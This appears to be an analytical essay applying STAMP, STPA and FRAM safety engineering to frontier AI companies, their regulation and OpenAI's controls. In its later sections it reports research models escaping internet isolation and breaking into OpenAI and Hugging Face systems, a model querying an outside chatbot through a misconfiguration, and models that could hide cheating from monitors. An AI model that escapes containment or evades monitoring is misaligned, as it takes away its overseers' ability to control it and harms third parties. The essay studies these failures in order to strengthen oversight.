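Jeffrey Snover, the software engineer who created Microsoft's PowerShell, went to the MIT workshop hoping for answers about AI safety and came away doubting that he had been asking the right question. In *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, he argues that AI is a component, and that only systems can be safe or unsafe. He gives the example of a hard disk. A hospital that keeps its only copy of patient records on one disk has an unsafe system, but the same disk could be part of a safe system that keeps copies at several sites. Similarly, he wouldn't worry about an AI model that can only report whether a picture shows a hot dog, however intelligent the model is, but he would worry if a rural emergency room used it to recommend diagnoses with no doctor checking them. Snover concludes that arguments about whether models are safe distract engineers from designing the systems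 around them.

The first part of this is ordinary STAMP and has practical consequences. Walsh and colleagues cite research from their own institute finding that people who test generative AI by attacking it focus on the model and pay too little attention to the system or real-world harm.

An engineer can build a safe system only if its components allow it. Amazon's analysis of the whole system produced eight requirements, one of which is that the robot's perception model must detect at least 98% of hazards. Negri relies on extensive training to meet that requirement.

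The comparison with disks also fails. A second disk helps because engineers know roughly how often disks fail, and two disks seldom fail at the same moment for the same reason. Two copies of an AI model have the same flaws, as two copies of the Mars Polar Lander's software would have had. Snover concedes much of this, writing that AI lacks the failure rates available for disks and that the tools for noticing when a model is going wrong are poor. He even calls measuring these flaws the most important unsolved problem in the field, which is hard to reconcile with treating work on models as a distraction.

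His hot dog example is safe because the system permits only two answers. Frontier developers sell models that can write code and operate other software, and customers pay for that range. The more actions a system permits, the more its safety depends on the model's behavior. A model that misled the people monitoring it would also weaken the controls around it. This matters most inside the companies themselves. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considers how their staff could lose the ability to check, reverse or stop an AI's changes in time.

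Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) take a more convincing position in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*. They also want to shift attention from the individual AI agent to the system, but their remedies still include improving the model. A frontier developer needs both approaches, especially since it often cannot know what systems its customers will build.

### What governments ask of frontier developers

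American states now ask frontier developers for several things that would belong in a safety management system. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade news site The Paypers, summarises two of the state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

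The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary but covers more of the companies' internal operations. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

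In STAMP's terms, most of these duties create feedback, either to the government or to the public. They are less specific about what a company must do to find hazards. None of these accounts mentions a required method of hazard analysis, though short summaries could omit such a detail. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) noted that some of the companies' own frameworks mentioned identifying hazards but described no structured way to do it.

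A government could require STPA by name. SAE International, an engineering standards body, published an STPA standard, J3307, in March 2025, partly so that contracts could refer to it. But Leveson warns in her tutorial against cultures of compliance and paperwork, in which companies satisfy the regulator and produce long safety documents that hardly affect the design.

STPA can fail in the same way. Thomas and Young (2026), in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, audited a government-funded project that had spent years applying STPA to an important information system with disappointing results. They scored the project zero on 57 of 70 items from the new standard. The engineers were talented and used the right terms, but they had skipped most of the required work. They had no formal training in STPA, no experienced facilitator and no plan for reviewing quality.

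Thomas and Young have an interest in blaming the execution, because Thomas co-developed STPA and Young created its security version. The scores are low enough to make their explanation plausible, even though the standard came out after the project started. A regulator that required STPA from AI companies would need staff who could recognise an analysis like this one. Thomas and Van Houdt report that even the FAA, which has taught STPA in internal classes since 2017, does not yet have enough people with that experience.

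## How well the method fits an AI company

Outsiders working from public documents have produced the closest study of how an AI company manages its own use of AI. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026), Aurelio Carlucci, Sean Fillingham, James Walpole and Jakub Kryś analysed an imaginary frontier developer whose engineers use AI agents to write code. They based it on the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies' reports on their models, and the laws of California and the European Union. They gave it reasonable safeguards, including automated monitoring of the agents, human review of their code and limits on what the agents can access. Then they used three methods to look for ways the company could still lose control.

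### Gaps on paper

System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), from a 2015 MIT thesis, applies STAMP to a system that exists only as a description. Analysts turn the description into a control structure, then check that every control loop is complete, that someone holds each safety responsibility, and that the controllers coordinate. Where the description lacks information, they record a gap instead of guessing. They then compare the requirements with outside evidence, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts, and mark each one as met, violated or unknown. They list the unknowns as things the company should disclose.

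Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 points of completeness or consistency to raise. The public documents describe the controls closest to the agents in some detail, but have much less on the people who manage those controls. Four control actions have no named owner:

- keeping the rules on what the model may access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, and writing the quarterly summaries that Californian law requires
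- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it drops
- reporting incidents to the regulator

The documents also describe mechanisms that limit what agents can do, but don't name anyone who writes and maintains the limits. This matters because reviewers look at one change at a time, so a series of small exceptions could loosen the limits a great deal without anyone deciding to.

The researchers also report that a named executive can expand deployment by allowing temporary internal use of a model before a full audit. They slightly overstate the problem when they say that nobody has a matching power to reduce deployment, because their own table lets the same executive restrict it as part of decisions about scaling. However, no named person can withdraw a model that employees are already using, which is the power a company would need most in an emergency.

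These are gaps in public documents, and the companies may well have filled them internally. For example, OpenAI has described pausing the internal deployment of a new model after the model worked around its restrictions, so somebody there could evidently order a withdrawal. But outsiders cannot judge how well that authority would stand up to pressure without knowing who holds it.

### Delay and drift

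For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues modelled three controllers: a safety team, a software engineer and the AI agent. Their main example of an unsafe control action is a shutdown order that comes too late. This can happen even when nothing breaks, because the safety team may notice the problem promptly but lose time getting approval, or the alert may wait in a queue. One monitoring system they drew on takes about 30 minutes to bring a finished session to a human reviewer, and an agent can make many changes in that time.

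The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), comes from outside STAMP. Analysts use it to study how ordinary variation in several activities can combine to cause harm, even when everyone is doing their job. In the imaginary company, staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and send more code to the same number of reviewers. Each decision is sensible, but all are made under the same pressure for speed, so the safeguards weaken together. A new model can also suddenly leave a gap in monitoring, because the monitors are still tuned to the old one.

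Reviewers can also become less independent of the agents they check. Over several months, the agents write more of the tests and documentation that people use to judge the agents' code. A reviewer who reads an agent's explanation first may check whether the code matches the explanation rather than whether the code is a good idea.

Leveson found similar drift at NASA before the loss of Columbia, so a company could look for it without FRAM. FRAM is useful here mainly for showing how safeguards that seem independent can weaken at the same time. FRAM's users should normally observe people at work, but the researchers had only documents, so they cannot say whether any real company is drifting in this way.

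The researchers also used AI models in all three analyses. In the STPA, one model produced about 250 scenarios and another grouped them into general types. The researchers reviewed the output and treat it as a set of candidates. A developer that used its own model this way would face one of the hazards they list, that a system influences the criteria people use to evaluate it.

### An illustration: upgrading an internal model

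In this invented example, a company wants to give its engineers a new coding model and puts the switch through its management of change procedure. The head of engineering tools, who owns the change, starts from the existing hazard analysis and finds the safeguards that depend on how the old model behaved. Her team then writes down the assumptions behind those safeguards, with a leading indicator and an agreed response for each assumption.

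| Assumption | Leading indicator | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|
| The monitors recognise harmful behaviour by the new model | They catch fewer planted test cases than before | Return to the old model and retune the monitors |
| Reviewers have time to check the agents' code | The number of changes per reviewer passes a limit | Cap the number of agents |
| Exceptions to access rules are temporary | Exceptions grow in number or age | Cancel the old ones and review the rule |
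| Staff can stop an agent before it does serious harm | In drills, the time from alert to halt passes a limit | Allow only work that staff can easily reverse |

The head of engineering tools has deadlines that depend on the new model, so she cannot approve it alone. An independent safety lead, who reports directly to the chief executive and the board, must also accept the assumptions. The safety lead can stop the rollout without her agreement.

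Fifty engineers try the model first. In the third week, the number of changes per reviewer passes the limit. Nothing has gone wrong and the engineers like the model, but the safety lead caps the number of agents that afternoon because everyone accepted that response before the trial began. The owner can have the cap lifted by finding more reviewers.

The table's usefulness depends on the team's guesses about what could matter. People seldom write down an assumption that seems obvious to them, as Shell's engineers found at Moerdijk. OpenAI had a similar experience in July 2026, when one of its research models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, got past the controls that kept it off the internet. The model broke into part of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It got online through an internal service for importing software packages, according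 to 日本時事新聞's Japanese-language report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

### OpenAI's controls

OpenAI tightened its controls after that incident and described them on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model passes through three stages: research, use by employees and public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm. Before employees use the model with access to the internet, internal messages and source code, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can tell when it does not.

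This is close to management of change, and OpenAI applies it at the points where a model's access grows most. A review between stages is less likely to catch gradual changes within a stage, such as reviewers falling behind. To catch those, a company needs leading indicators like the ones in the table.

OpenAI also has a central system that, according to its *Control Room*, halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If the system itself fails, the output stops too. These are good design choices in STPA's terms, because the analysis covers stop orders that never take effect as well as orders that nobody gives.

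An incident on 20 September shows where such a system helps. A research model exploited a configuration error and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff took 2.5 hours to stop the job.

Most of the delay therefore came after a person was looking at the problem, and a faster switch would do little to shorten it. OpenAI now pauses the work automatically if it detects that a research model has reached the internet, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). This removes the human decision from one clear-cut case, but in less obvious cases somebody still has to decide, and that may still take hours.

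OpenAI responded more firmly to the incident itself. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, investigated the cause, and blocked the route at two independent layers. Leveson would probably approve of treating a limited breach this seriously, since a company that waits for a major loss before making changes acts too late to prevent it.

Leveson might be less satisfied with who makes the final decisions at OpenAI. Under the April 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. The framework gives safety specialists direct access to the leaders, but not the veto that SUBSAFE gives its independent technical authority.

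### The dispute over safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI wrote that this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

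Leveson objects to safety arguments that people write after the design is finished, because an argument cannot make a finished design safer, and people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe while they can still change it. Simon Mylius argues in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (June 2025) that STPA can strengthen a safety case by finding causes of harm that a less structured search might miss.

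The two positions are compatible if the STPA comes first and the safety case must address its findings. OpenAI's proposed timing helps, because documents that a team writes before training continues can still change the training. But the timing does not remove the bias Leveson describes, since a team that wants to continue has a strong incentive to write a favourable argument. The company could reduce the bias by having people outside that team do the hazard analysis.

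### Unfamiliar models and private data

STPA is harder to apply when engineers cannot predict how the thing they control will behave. The designers of TCAS could assume a top speed for aircraft, but nobody can state a comparable limit for a new AI model. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) offers some help by giving analysts prompts about how AI could cause each part of a control loop to fail.

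The paper acknowledges that it covers only one simple kind of control system, already in operation. It does not fully address systems with several AI agents, systems that modify their own training, or systems in which humans and AI share control. It also leaves out alignment, the problem of making a model pursue the goals its developers intend, and treats the method's use for artificial general intelligence as an open question. These omissions matter a great deal for frontier developers. OpenAI, for instance, has used 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem.

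Speed is another difficulty. BAE Systems Submarines had no formal STPA outputs after 18 months, and a frontier developer may replace its best model several times in that period. Carlucci and colleagues treat a mismatch between a model and its safeguards as a hazard. When a model becomes too capable for its safeguards, they would require the company to strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. Staff can follow that rule without fully understanding the model, but they still have to measure what it can do. The researchers therefore want systems analysis to supplement tests of models. A company's chain of command also changes more slowly than its models, so much of the analysis should still apply after an upgrade.

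Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would plausibly draw different control structures from the same documents and find different hazards. They reply that this is normal for qualitative methods, which are meant to make judgements open to inspection, not eliminate them. That answer is reasonable for a company trying to improve its own management, but less helpful to a regulator comparing two companies, because a longer list of hazards might only mean that one company had better analysts. The researchers also don't rank their findings, because they lack the operational data to estimate severity and likelihood, so the company would have to decide what to fix first.

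Carlucci and colleagues learned more from public documents than they expected, but they could not check whether safeguards hold up over time. An auditor would need to know how much activity the monitors cover, how long staff take to act on alerts, how much code each reviewer handles, and how many exceptions are in force. Most of those data are private, and publishing the details could expose weaknesses to attackers, so they propose summaries for the public and full data for a designated auditor, such as a government AI safety institute, under a duty of confidentiality.

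OpenAI began something similar in November 2026. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside research organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would assess the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. They work in a secure environment on site, under rules about publication and conflicts of interest. An auditor using STAMP would also want to examine budgets, deadlines and who can overrule whom.

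### Competition and misleading feedback

Carlucci and colleagues draw the boundary of their system around the company, so its rivals fall outside and competition can appear only as pressure on the people inside. In one of their scenarios, a controller knows the safe action but does not take it because it would disadvantage the organisation or the controller. Carlucci and colleagues offer no specific remedy for this scenario.

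OpenAI's recent history suggests that a company can slow down despite this pressure. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's August slowdown may have been the first public case of a frontier developer delaying a model specifically over cybersecurity. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground, and it wants its rivals to accept the same limits.

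STAMP can account for competition between companies if analysts draw the system boundary widely enough to include regulators as controllers of every company. A rule that applies to all the companies reduces the competitive disadvantage of being cautious. Without such a rule, the safety lead in the invented example could still stop a rollout, but would answer to a chief executive who was watching competitors release their own models.

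Even determined managers need feedback they can trust. OpenAI evaluates how easy its models are to monitor, both during training and before release. According to 日本時事新聞, a model is easier to monitor if it writes out its intention to cheat in its reasoning. A company that penalised a model for such admissions might therefore see fewer of them while the model cheated just as much. Californian construction firms made much the same mistake when they rewarded workers for reporting fewer accidents.

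FRAM is poorly suited to this problem if the model is deliberately evading its monitors. FRAM's users assume that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, and Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that deliberate evasion would violate that assumption. STAMP does not depend on this assumption, and their STPA lists false or fabricated feedback among the possible causes of an unsafe decision.

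An analyst who finds that cause would normally ask for a second source of feedback that the model cannot influence. Engineers can often get this for a model's actions by inspecting the files it changed instead of relying on its own account, but they have no equally direct way to check what it intends.
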